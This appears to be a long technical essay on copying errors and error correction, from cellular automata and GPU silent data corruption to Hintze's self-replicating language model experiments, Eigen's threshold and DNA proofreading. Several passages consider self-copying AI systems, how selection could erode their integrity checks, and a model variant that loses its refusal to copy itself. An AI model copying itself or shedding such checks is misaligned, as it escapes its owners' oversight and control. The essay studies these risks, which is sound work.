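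The guarantee of indefinite storage applies only to an infinite grid. A finite grid with errors eventually loses its bit, though the expected time before this happens grows exponentially with the grid's size. Gács and John Reif extended the idea from storing one bit to arbitrary computation. Their 1988 design is a three-dimensional automaton in which each symbol of the computation fills a plane of cells, and Toom's rule keeps the cells in each plane in agreement.

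In a single row of cells, an island has only two ends, and no known simple rule can determine which way to move them. Gács (1986) solved this with a far more complicated design. The cells form groups, and each group behaves like one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Groups of those cells simulate a third automaton, and so on. Gács (2018) explains in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that a failure at one level requires roughly two failures close together at the level below, so an error rate of *e* becomes about *e*² at the next level and *e*⁴ at the one after. The grouping exists only in the states of the cells, so errors damage it too, and the cells must constantly rebuild it.

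Gács also explains why occasional comparison is not enough. If two computers run side by side and compare results from time to time, both will probably develop faults between comparisons, so correction has to take place everywhere and all the time.

These results show that a system can preserve information even when errors can occur in any of its cells. However, they assume that faults can change a cell's state but not the rule it follows. A copied checker's rule is stored as data, so an error can change the rule itself.

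Hardware can break the same assumption. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 study by Sterpone and Violante of triple voting on reprogrammable chips, which store their circuit layout in memory. Up to 13% of radiation-induced bit flips could get past the voting, because the radiation altered that layout as well as the data passing through the circuits.

### Errors in the hardware that runs AI

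Large AI systems now run on so many chips that rare faults turn up regularly. The most troublesome kind is silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without warning. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about. The usual cause is a defect in the silicon, which may appear only at certain temperatures, with certain data, or after months of use. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones.

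Error-correcting memory can fix many faults, but not all. Ko and colleagues report that during 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's language model with 405 billion weights, memory errors that the GPUs could not correct caused 72 interruptions, an average of one every 18 hours. The memory chips can correct 16 neighbouring bits internally, but a single broken driver circuit can corrupt 32. In these cases the code still detected the damage, so the job stopped instead of continuing with wrong numbers.

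Codes in memory cannot detect a mistake in the calculation. If a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong product with valid check bits. The errors also differ from those that simple codes are designed to handle. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million hours of computing time and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors affected more than one bit.

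While training Gemini 2.5, Google reran any step that produced odd measurements and compared checksums from each device to find the faulty one. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reran about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those reruns revealed hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The true rate may be higher, because Google would not have rerun a corrupted step whose measurements looked normal.

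Such steps matter because training, like copying, builds each state on the one before. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared healthy machines with machines that had real faults. Wrong values were rare on average, but some were wrong by large factors. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that the size of an error is a poor guide to its lasting effect. Some large disturbances faded as training went on, while some smaller ones left permanent damage. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that permanent GPU faults can distort a model's weights without visibly changing the measurements developers watch.

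Developers usually recover by removing the faulty machine and returning to a saved checkpoint. If they notice the fault late, the checkpoint may already contain the damage. Meta also describes repeating randomly chosen steps on separate "shadow" machines and halting if the results differ, but says this requires major changes to the training software and a lot of extra hardware.

Storage errors can also occur in clusters, which the one-in-a-trillion example does not show. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 CERN study in which 128 MB out of about 97 petabytes written to disk had become permanently corrupted. That is more than one byte in a billion, or an average of about 170 bytes per copy of a 140 GB model. But the study counted only 500 errors. If those account for all the damage, each one corrupted about 256 KB, and only about one copy in 1,400 would have been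 affected. A code designed for scattered single errors could not repair those copies.

The same paper describes a study of 1.53 million disk drives by the storage company NetApp. The study recorded more than 400,000 mismatches between data and checksums over 41 months. The systems that combine several disks to guard against failure missed 30,000 of these mismatches, which were found only when a separate process read through all the stored data.

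### What flipped bits do to a model

Neural networks tolerate small errors in their weights but not enormous ones. Ko and colleagues show that in bfloat16, flipping one of the seven mantissa bits changes a weight by at most half its size. But flipping the top exponent bit can make a weight enormous, and in a language model a single such error can spread to the processing of other words and persist through later layers.

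Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of three models. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, did noticeably worse on school science questions when one bit in ten billion was flipped. At one in a billion, it did no better than guessing in any of the 100 trials. An older image-recognition network was unaffected at that rate.

Simple arithmetic largely explains these results. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128 billion bits in its weights, so an error rate of one in ten billion gives about 13 wrong bits. One bit in sixteen is the top bit of an exponent, so the chance that at least one error hits a top bit is about 57%. With ten times as many errors, a hit is almost certain. By the same arithmetic, each copy of the 70-billion-weight model made at one error in a trillion would have about a 7% chance of such a hit.

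Other experiments confirm that the average effect is mild and the worst effect severe. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a Phi model scored an average of 63.97 on 13 benchmarks with one flipped bit in a single weight, and 61.92 with two in the same weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small model, OPT-125M, with weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent. Even with three wrong bits in every ten thousand, the model stayed close to normal in most of 500 trials, but it lost quality catastrophically in 26.

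Some failures are also easier to notice than others. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent text, sudden breakdowns and gradual changes of meaning among the effects. A test that only checks whether a copy responds could miss a change of meaning.

Since only large errors do much harm, Ko and colleagues propose RangeGuard, a code that ignores small ones. It divides the possible values of a weight into ranges and uses the check bits to protect only the range each weight falls in. If an error moves a weight into a different range, the corrector replaces the weight with a typical value from the correct range. In their simulations, Llama-3.2-1B kept working with one wrong bit in a million, and the code used no more memory than GPUs already set aside for check bits.

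The repaired weight is close to the original but rarely equal to it, so a hash check would reject the repaired model, just as it rejects a quantised one. RangeGuard also doesn't correct errors within a range. These small errors hardly matter when a server reloads the model from an intact file, but when each copy is made from the previous one, they would pass to the next generation and could accumulate.

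### Why codes do not stop deliberate changes

Like a checksum, an error-correcting code contains no secret, so it protects against random errors but not against someone who knows the formula. An intruder can replace 0110011, the codeword for 1011, with 1110000, the codeword for 1000. All three checks pass, so the corrector changes nothing. A code with a larger minimum distance only makes the intruder change more bits.

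Voting has the same weakness. If someone alters two of three copies in the same way, the altered version wins the vote, and a corrector will then overwrite the intact copy to match. If the voters are separate computers, a compromised one can also send different answers to different machines. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 1982 result by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that reliable agreement despite *f* such computers requires at least 3*f* + 1 in total, or four to withstand one. Signed messages can relax that requirement because they make it possible to prove that a computer sent conflicting answers.

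Toom's rule tolerates errors that favour one value, and even errors that are not fully independent, but its proof requires that any given large group of cells rarely fails all at once. Someone who can rewrite the whole grid at once violates that condition, and the rule then preserves the new value as reliably as it preserved the old one.

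## Copying errors that are inherited

An error-correcting code repairs damage within one file or one memory. If the repair fails and the damaged system copies itself, its descendants inherit the damage and add new errors. At one error per trillion bits copied, the 70-billion-weight model from the voting example gains about 1.12 wrong bits per copy, so a line of 100 successive unchecked copies would end with about 112.

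Some errors also change how well a copy can copy itself. Variants that leave more working copies then become more common, whether or not they still do what their makers wanted. This is natural selection, which requires only copying, inherited differences and unequal success at copying.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 Manfred Eigen, a German chemist, calculated how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve the information in a molecule such as RNA. His model compares an intact version with damaged variants that all copy themselves more slowly. Suppose the intact version makes *s* copies for every one that a damaged version makes. If each of its *L* units has a chance *u* of going wrong, a copy is intact with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, or about e^(−*uL*). The intact version therefore makes *s* × e^(−*uL*) intact copies for every copy that a damaged version makes. It can keep its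 place only if that number is above 1, which means

*L* < ln(*s*) / *u*

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution* gives the threshold in this form and notes that it limits the length of RNA virus genomes.

With *s* = 2, the intact version disappears if half or fewer of the copies it makes are intact. It settles at 20% of the population if 60% of those copies are intact, and at 80% if 90% are.

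For the 1.12-trillion-bit model with *s* = 2, the threshold is 0.69 divided by 1.12 trillion, or about 6 errors in 10 trillion bits. The error rate of one in a trillion bits is above that. Only about 33% of copies would be intact, so the intact model would make 0.65 intact copies for every copy a damaged model makes. The intact model would disappear even though it copies itself twice as fast.

This figure can mislead because it treats every bit as equally important. According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017), the length formula applies only if one version is best and all the others are equally bad. In a real model, many single-bit errors make almost no difference. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* allows for this with a measure called neutral fidelity, which ignores errors that do not affect the organism. If only the top exponent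 bit of each weight mattered, *L* would be 70 billion and the threshold would rise to about one error in 100 billion bits, 16 times as high.

The figure can also be too high. If an error does little harm, the intact version has only a slight advantage. With *s* = 1.001, the threshold is about 700 times lower than with *s* = 2. Selection can therefore preserve the parts of a model that matter most for copying while small errors build up in the rest.

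Even when the error rate is below the threshold, the intact version is sure to survive forever only in an infinite population. In a finite population, chance will eventually eliminate it, but *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) notes that the expected time until that happens grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate drops below the threshold.

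Eigen's result leads to a paradox about early life. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) reports that copying without proofreading makes about one error per 100 to 1,000 units, which limits a sequence to roughly that length. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that a sequence that short could not encode error-correcting enzymes, and without those enzymes it could not grow longer. A self-copying AI system hardly has this problem, because its checker can be tiny compared with its weights. A sound checker also stops damaged copies from reproducing, so the intact version no longer has to compete with them. The threshold matters mainly when there is no checker or when the checker has come to accept too many errors.

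### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

Harmful errors can accumulate in a small population even when selection works against each of them. When individuals copy themselves without mixing genes, the few with the fewest errors may, by chance, all fail to leave an equally good copy. Errors that reverse earlier ones are very rare, so the population cannot easily recover the lost group, and the next-best group can then disappear in the same way. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* recounts that the geneticist Hermann Muller pointed this out and that Joseph Felsenstein named it Muller's ratchet, with each loss of the best group counting as one click.

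Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, modelled this process. Suppose a population has room for *K* individuals, each copy gains *m* new errors on average, and each error reduces reproduction by a fraction *h*. When selection and new errors balance, the expected number of individuals without errors is

*K* × e^(−*m*(1 − *h*)/*h*)

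With 1,000 individuals, *h* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.1, about seven have no errors, and chance could easily eliminate them. Doubling *m* to 0.2 reduces the expected number to 0.06, so the population will almost certainly lose its last error-free individual.

If inherited errors keep accumulating, individuals eventually leave fewer than one surviving copy each on average. The population then shrinks, and errors continue to accumulate until it dies out. Biologists call this mutational meltdown. If an individual without errors leaves two surviving copies on average, and each additional error reduces that number by half a percent, the population starts to shrink when individuals carry about 138 errors on average.

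Lansch-Justen and colleagues found that the time to extinction increases only with the logarithm of the population's maximum size, so a much larger population does not last much longer. Errors that do moderate harm cause the fastest extinction, because selection removes very harmful ones efficiently and nearly harmless ones can accumulate in large numbers before they matter. The model assumes that nothing restores a lost version, but the owner of a self-copying AI system can undo any number of these losses by restarting from an intact stored copy, provided someone has kept one and notices that the descendants have become worse.

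### Language models that copy themselves with errors

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether these processes also occur when a language model makes its own successor, and compared five ways of making one.

| Way of copying | What the child inherits | Source of errors | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | the exact weights | none | a file copy | copies itself but cannot evolve |
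| Retrain from a text (the "genome") | the text | slips in writing out the text | training a small model | selection improves the copying, and unselected content drifts |
| Copy and alter the weights | the altered weights | changes made by the copying program | a file copy | dies out, stops changing, or improves slightly and stalls |
| Train a child on the parent's output | the genome and some of the parent's knowledge | slips in writing out the genome, and incomplete learning | days of GPU time | genome almost exact, much knowledge lost |
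| Copy the weights and fine-tune them | the weights and a set of training texts | changes to the texts | one fine-tuning run | not tested |

The first row assumes error-free hardware, so in practice it needs a hash check. Most of the experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Hintze's environment, called the box, ran the models' programs and training and prompted each new model for its output. The experiments therefore show how errors pass from parent to child, but not whether such a system could survive on computers that nobody had prepared for it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestral programs and ran the experiments under Hintze's supervision.

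In the simplest retraining experiment, the genome was a Python program of 1,791 bytes. When the box ran it, the program trained a new model to reproduce the program's text. The box then prompted the new model and ran whatever text it produced. Any wrong character was a mutation. There were 14, 15 and 14 exact copies in three successive generations of 20 offspring each. The others failed, because almost any change breaks a program. When Hintze added comments, which Python ignores, one mutant had an altered word in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its children inherited the altered word, as did all 20 children of one of those children.

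To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze then started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model had the same computing budget, and whatever it did not use for its own training went to producing offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. This happened to produce a larger model in one case and faster learning in the other.

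An earlier population had a different outcome because Hintze chose parents only by how few resources they used to copy themselves. One mutant had lost its settings and barely trained its model, so it used very few. In generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. Both outcomes are possible, but each comes from a single population, so we can't tell how often either happens.

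### Populations whose weights were the inherited material

In another experiment, each child inherited its parent's weights directly. The parent model generated the text of a program that copied the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the child. The text also contained a controller for a simple game in which an agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Models with better controllers left more offspring.

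Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, with 100 models per population, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor had 10,761 weights. At the highest rate, one change per 10,000 weights, each copy had about one altered weight on average. At the lowest rate, three changes per million weights, about one copy in 30 had an altered weight.

At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by about generation 1,330. At the next rate down, three changes per 100,000 weights, 12 died out. Hintze attributes the extinctions to mutational meltdown. Most of the text was copying code rather than controller, so most mutations that changed the text damaged that code. At the three lower rates, the share of working models fell from about 90% to 26% at the highest of the three, and to 61% and 75% at the other two. Hintze stopped 18 populations early because they had become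 too slow to simulate.

The controllers improved little. The ancestor handled 50% of the game's trials correctly, and the average among working models reached only 57 to 60%.

Twelve populations at the highest rate survived but stopped changing. For 20 generations in a row, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. Nearly every working model in these populations had a mutation that put the characters #0 in the line of code that altered the weights. Python treats everything after a # on a line as a comment, so the program skipped the instruction to mutate and saved an exact copy.

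All 12 populations evolved this change independently. It spread because exact copies of a working model also work, whereas other models lost some of their offspring to harmful mutations. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which any child identical to its parent left no offspring. All 80 died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

These mutations were much more frequent than errors in ordinary file copying, and an instruction Hintze had put in the program caused them. An AI system that only copies its weight file has no such instruction to lose. But the result shows that selection can make copying more accurate by changing the copying program, without anyone intending it.

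### What changes when selection ignores it

Hintze also followed three single lines of retrained models, each with different extra content in its genome. At every step, the fittest of a few children replaced the parent.

One lineage had a short story in its comments. Selection favoured accurate copying that used little computation, regardless of what happened to the story. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and many of its words, and had shrunk from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Over the same period, the computation needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold.

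The second lineage had 100 facts in its genome and was trained to answer questions about them. Selection did not depend on its answers either. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines containing these facts had changed, and the number of questions the model answered correctly had fallen from 100 to 84. A test of whether the model still copied itself would not have detected this loss.

In the third line, Hintze selected only for skill at the block-catching game. The controller became perfect at step 107, but the copying program deteriorated. A mutation at step 2 damaged the rule that ended training once the model had learned its text well enough. Training then ran to its maximum length in two of the three models measured, doubling the computation needed to make a copy. At step 97, the part of the program that varied the controller changed itself and could no longer write three of the 12 letters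 used in controllers.

None of these models had an integrity checker. The nearest equivalent was the rule that ended training, since it tested whether a copy was good enough. This rule broke early and stayed broken because selection did not penalize the extra training that resulted.

### A model that trains its successor

The last experiment used a small but real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 600 million weights. Hintze first fine-tuned it to write out a genome, which was a program of 14,258 bytes. When run, the program collected text from the parent model and trained a child, which started from random weights, to predict words as the parent did. The child also learned to write out the genome.

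The child trained on the most text, about 2 billion tokens, copied the genome well. Of 16 offspring genomes that Hintze tested, 13 worked and 11 were exact. But the child learned much less of its parent's knowledge, answering 28 of 100 factual questions where the parent answered 79. On seven standard tests, its margin over guessing was about a third of the parent's. It was more likely to keep the facts on which its parent's confidence was highest.

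Training this child took about two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze measured only one generation in full but expects each further generation to lose more, because earlier research found that models trained on other models' output lose rare material. A checker that compared only the genome would have accepted most of these children, since the program was intact, while one that compared the weights would have rejected them all, because each had learned new weights from scratch.

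### Copying accuracy in Tierra and Avida

Thomas Ray's Tierra was a simulated computer whose memory held many small programs competing for space and processor time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the first program, which was 80 instructions long. The program measured its own length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there, one instruction at a time. The simulator flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

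One such flip caused a program to treat a marker in its middle as the one at its end. The program therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. The short program could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run code in their neighbours' memory, so it used a neighbour's copying routine. These parasites appeared repeatedly and spread as long as programs with a copying routine were nearby, because a shorter program takes less time to copy. Ray calls them "sloppy replicators" because they also scrambled code as they moved it.

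Ray (1994) reports in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that programs shrank fastest when mutations affected one individual in four per generation. At higher rates, whole communities sometimes died out.

Avida, a later system of the same kind, gives each program its own protected memory. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) found that Avida genomes tended to become shorter at high mutation rates, which left fewer places for errors to occur. This fits Eigen's formula, in which a smaller *L* allows a larger *u*. Programs can also adapt by tolerating errors better. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes earlier Avida experiments in which programs that copied slowly but withstood mutations outcompeted faster, more fragile ones.

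Some copying errors in Avida come from the programs themselves rather than the simulator. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes programs whose copying routines put instructions in the wrong place. Such a program can produce altered offspring even when no random error occurs. Most of these offspring fail, but some survive.

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida to study how accurate copying becomes when selection can change it. They first fixed the mutation rate at different values and found that populations adapted best over about 15,000 generations at around 4.6 mutations per copy of a 100-instruction program. Then they let each program inherit its own mutation rate, with small random changes. Populations ended far below the best rate, whether they started above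 or below it, and were much less well adapted.

In direct contests, programs that never mutated drove programs with the best long-term mutation rate extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 trials, because most mutations do immediate harm, while the benefits of the rare good ones come later. Mutation rates did settle near the best value when Clune and colleagues designed a simpler environment in which every step towards a better program was itself an improvement.

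Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found that selection can keep copying less accurate when the environment changes. They tested populations of programs with three different starting mutation rates. In those that started with one mutation per 1,000 instructions, the typical rate fell to about 7 per million in a constant environment. It stayed at about 9 per 10,000, roughly 125 times as high, when the environment switched between two sets of rewarded tasks about every 30 generations. Under this switching, offspring that differed from their parents were more likely to suit the next environment. When the environment switched every three generations, too fast for programs to keep up, the rate fell again.

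In both studies, the simulator introduced the copying errors, so a program needed no extra time to copy accurately. Clune and colleagues expect that mutation rates would be higher if accuracy did take extra time. Biologists have studied this trade-off between speed and accuracy in viruses. They also know of bacteria and yeast, called mutators, that copy their DNA less accurately because their error control is damaged.

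### When selection keeps a check

Checking a copy also takes time. Kliukovkin's slower method of hashing a large model, for example, added 53% to the download time. Selection keeps a check if systems with it make more working copies in the same time than systems without it. Suppose an unchecked system makes 100 copies in the time a checked one makes 80 working copies. If damage stops 10% of the unchecked copies from working, 90 are left, and the unchecked system spreads faster. If damage stops 30%, only 70 are left, and the checked system spreads faster.

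This comparison counts only damage that stops a copy from copying. A model can lose facts, or become willing to help with dangerous requests, and still copy itself perfectly. Checking for that kind of damage reduces the number of copies made without producing any extra, so selection tends to remove the check unless something outside the system gives copies that have it an advantage. People can do that by running their own tests and shutting down copies that fail, much as Hintze kept only the models with the best controllers.

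Some damage could help a system spread. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to copy itself in most runs. A variant that had lost this tendency would have made more attempts, and so would any copies that inherited the change.

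## DNA proofreading and repair

Cells check their DNA with proteins encoded in that same DNA. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the gene *dnaQ* encodes a protein that removes wrong bases during copying, and *mutS*, *mutL* and *mutH* encode proteins that correct errors afterwards. A copying error in any of these genes can weaken the check in every descendant, so mutation rates themselves evolve, as Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) point out in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Cells are a real case of a copied checker, and biologists have deliberately damaged the checks to study the effects.

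### Three stages of error control

DNA has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of base: A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C with G, so each strand determines the other. Before a cell divides, the strands separate and an enzyme, DNA polymerase, builds a new partner for each. Errors have to get past three stages:

1. In base selection, the polymerase closes around each new base and the old one opposite. A correct pair fits the pocket and reacts quickly, while a wrong pair fits badly and reacts slowly.
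2. In proofreading, the delay after a wrong base gives the end of the new strand time to peel away and move 3 or 4 nanometres to a second site, which cuts off the last base. The strand then returns and the polymerase tries again.
3. In mismatch repair, other proteins find pairs that do not match and remove a stretch of the new strand around the error. A polymerase then fills the gap.

| Stage completed | General estimate of errors per base | Measured in *Bacillus subtilis* |
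|---|---|---|
| Base selection | 1 in 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Proofreading | 1 in 1 million to 100 million | 1 in 59 million |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 100 million to 10 billion | 1 in 3 billion |

*Fidelity of DNA replication* (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018) gives the first and last of the general estimates. It also reports that proofreading improves accuracy 100- to 1,000-fold, which implies the middle one.

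The measurements come from Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025), in *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators*. They gave *B. subtilis* faulty versions of a proofreading gene, a mismatch repair gene or both, which they could switch on with a chemical. Each day they started a new colony from a single old one, which left selection little chance to remove mutants. They later sequenced the DNA. The final figure uses earlier data from a closely related strain, because their own normal bacteria gained only one substitution during the experiment.

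The two columns differ most for the polymerase alone. The general estimate covers many polymerases, and those that copy bacterial genomes may be more accurate than most. Tanneur and colleagues cite about one error in a million for *E. coli*, both in test tubes and in living cells. The estimates for mismatch repair are closer. *Stability across the Whole Nuclear Genome* (2021) reports a 50- to 130-fold improvement in yeasts, thale cress, roundworms and chicken cells.

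These stages are not fully independent. Tanneur and colleagues found that proofreading tends to miss the errors its own polymerase makes most often. If the polymerase makes an error ten times as often in one short sequence as in another, the error is roughly a hundred times as common there after proofreading. This would make sense if the wrong pairs that fit the pocket best also cause the shortest delay, leaving the least time for proofreading.

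Mismatch repair also has a limited capacity. Switching off proofreading raised the mutation rate 164-fold in bacteria with mismatch repair, but only 34-fold in bacteria without it. Tanneur and colleagues conclude that the extra errors overwhelmed mismatch repair, so the bacteria that started with both checks in effect lost part of each. In a simple version of their model, repair can handle up to four errors per generation. Only 7 to 8% of the polymerase's errors occurred while repair was overwhelmed, but they caused at least three quarters of the mutations.

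The same thing seems to happen in *E. coli*. *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli* (Jago, Green and colleagues, 2026) pooled 117,807 substitutions from 32 experiments. Strains without mismatch repair had about 120 times the normal mutation rate, and strains without proofreading had about 4,000 times the normal rate. The second figure probably overstates the effect of proofreading alone, because it includes errors that an overloaded repair system failed to fix.

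### The old strand as the reference value

When an A is paired with a C, one of the bases is wrong, but the pair alone does not show which. A code that stores each bit twice has the same weakness. According to *Mismatch Repair* (2021), a repair system that could not tell the new strand from the old would correct only half of the errors and turn the rest into mutations.

*E. coli* distinguishes the old strand from the new one by a chemical tag. An enzyme called Dam attaches a methyl group to the A in each GATC sequence some minutes after the polymerase has passed. Until then, only the old strand is tagged. MutS detects a mismatch and, with MutL, activates MutH, which cuts the untagged strand at a GATC site, leaving the old strand as the reference value for the repair.

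*Replication-coupled hemimethylation in Escherichia coli K-12* (2026) describes how researchers worked out which strand of mismatched DNA the bacteria repair. Glickman and Radman found that bacteria without a working *dam* gene had the same pattern of mutations as those without *mutH*, *mutL* or *mutS*. Lu, Clark and Modrich then added mismatched DNA to a cell extract and showed that repair took place on the strand without methyl tags.

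Repair can fail if the new strand is tagged too soon, because MutH does not cut DNA with tags on both strands. *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate* (2024) followed individual errors in living *E. coli* and found that an extra copy of the *dam* gene left more of them unrepaired. *Cytosine methylation contributes to the fitness of Caulobacter cells* (2026) explains that with no tags at all, MutH can cut both strands and break the DNA in two. A checker without its reference value can therefore damage a payload that had only one error.

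Most other organisms lack this system of tags. In yeast and animals, the signals that identify the new strand appear to include breaks in it. *The Mlh1-Pms1 endonuclease uses ATP to preserve DNA discontinuities* (2024) examines these breaks. A ring-shaped protein that slides along the DNA during copying may also provide a signal. Its two faces differ, so its orientation may indicate which strand is new (Li, 2016, *Clamping down on mismatches*). Tanneur and colleagues consider it still unclear how most bacteria, and all organisms whose cells have a nucleus, identify the new strand.

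All these signals identify the older strand, which is not necessarily the correct one. If a mismatch lasts until the next round of copying, each strand gets a new partner that matches it, and one of the two resulting DNA molecules has the error as an ordinary pair that mismatch repair can no longer detect. The same thing happens when a program computes a new reference value each time it is copied.

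### Kinetic proofreading

The difference in binding strength between right and wrong bases would alone allow about one error in 10,000 to 100,000, according to *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* (2021), but animals, plants and fungi make only about one in a billion. John Hopfield, in 1974, and Jacques Ninio independently proposed kinetic proofreading as an explanation for accuracy in molecular copying generally. In this process, a cell uses the same small difference several times in succession, as *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* (2024) describes.

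In one version of the idea, a molecule that binds must stay in place for a waiting period *τ* before it becomes part of the product. If it detaches at rate *k*, the chance that it stays that long is e^(−*kτ*). Suppose right molecules detach at an average rate of once per millisecond and wrong ones at five times per millisecond.

| Waiting time | Right molecules still bound | Wrong molecules still bound | Ratio |
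|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 37% | 0.67% | 55 to 1 |
| 2 milliseconds | 14% | 0.0045% | 2,981 to 1 |

Doubling the wait squares the ratio, but it also loses nearly two thirds of the correct molecules that would have passed after one millisecond. These molecules have to bind again, which takes more time.

The scheme also needs energy. If every step could run backwards as easily as forwards, molecules could enter the last stage from the other end and skip the delay. Cells prevent this with a step that uses up a fuel molecule such as GTP and almost never reverses (*Trade-offs and thermodynamics of energy-relay proofreading*, 2024). If a molecule detaches after that step, the fuel is wasted. DNA polymerase loses energy in a similar way, because each base arrives with the energy needed to attach it, and cutting the base off does not recover that energy.

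*Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading* (2024) finds that making DNA copying more accurate always makes it slower. But in a model of how immune cells recognise foreign molecules, *Identifying feasible operating regimes for early T-cell recognition* (2018) finds that extremely slow operation increases errors if some molecules can bypass the early steps. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) argues that speed, accuracy and energy trade off only near the limits of what a system's reactions allow. It also finds that real proofreading systems have evolved close to those limits, so the trade-off probably does matter to cells.

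### Yeast without either check

Yeast spores that lack both proofreading and mismatch repair begin to grow but stop after six or seven divisions. In *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* (2011), Herr, Ogawa and colleagues tested how many errors yeast can survive. They gave each cell a normal copy of a polymerase gene and a copy with a change in its proofreading region, on separate rings of DNA. They then grew the cells on a chemical that killed any cell still carrying the normal copy. The survivors had to rely on the altered polymerase, with or without working mismatch repair.

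Cells with working mismatch repair formed normal colonies with all 21 altered polymerases in the study. When repair was missing, cells still survived with the polymerases that had raised the mutation rate only 2- to 8-fold in cells with repair, but fewer than one cell in 100,000 formed a colony with the four that had raised it 25- to 50-fold.

Herr and colleagues compared many yeast strains and put the limit on the mutation rate at about one disabling mutation per gene per 1,000 divisions, more than 1,000 times the normal rate. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so a cell at this limit loses about six at each division, and on average one of the six is essential for life. This is an error threshold like Eigen's, though some strains already grew more slowly at a tenth of that rate.

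A few cells survived beyond the limit. Herr and colleagues collected 113 independent survivors from cells with the same faulty polymerase and no mismatch repair. All 113 still had the original proofreading fault. In 39, a second change in the polymerase compensated for it, and the other 74 apparently had compensating changes in other genes. When the researchers tested the polymerase changes in cells with mismatch repair, the weakest cut the mutation rate threefold and the strongest brought it back to normal. Some of these changes probably made the polymerase more selective. Others may have made it let go of mismatched DNA more easily, so that other enzymes could remove the error.

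A cell can survive a fault because a second change compensates for it, even though the fault remains. In *Normally lethal amino acid substitutions suppress an ultramutator DNA Polymerase δ variant*, Dennis, McKay-Fleisch and colleagues (2017) studied a polymerase with faults in both proofreading and base selection. Two of the changes that rescued cells with this polymerase were lethal in cells without the base selection fault. Correcting that fault alone would therefore have killed the cells that those two changes had rescued.

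### Mutators in Lenski's experiment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and they have been evolving in the laboratory ever since. By 50,000 generations, six had become mutators, typically with about 100 times the original rate of point mutations, according to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*. Spontaneous mutations had damaged their DNA repair genes.

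Damage to proofreading or repair genes harms a bacterium surprisingly little. In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), the original strain gained about one point mutation in 2,000 copies of its genome. A mutator with 100 times that rate gains one in 20, so most of its offspring still have no new mutation. The mutators' estimated disadvantage in the LTEE is about 1%. Selection removes them slowly when the disadvantage is that small, and new ones keep appearing because damage to any of a dozen or so large genes can produce them.

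A rare mutator can then take over by luck. Suppose mutators make up 0.05% of a population and each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next very useful mutation. The chance that a mutator produces it is about 5%. These bacteria do not mix genes, so the broken repair gene spreads along with the useful mutation. After 14 such mutations have spread through the population, the chance that at least one came from a mutator is just over 50%.

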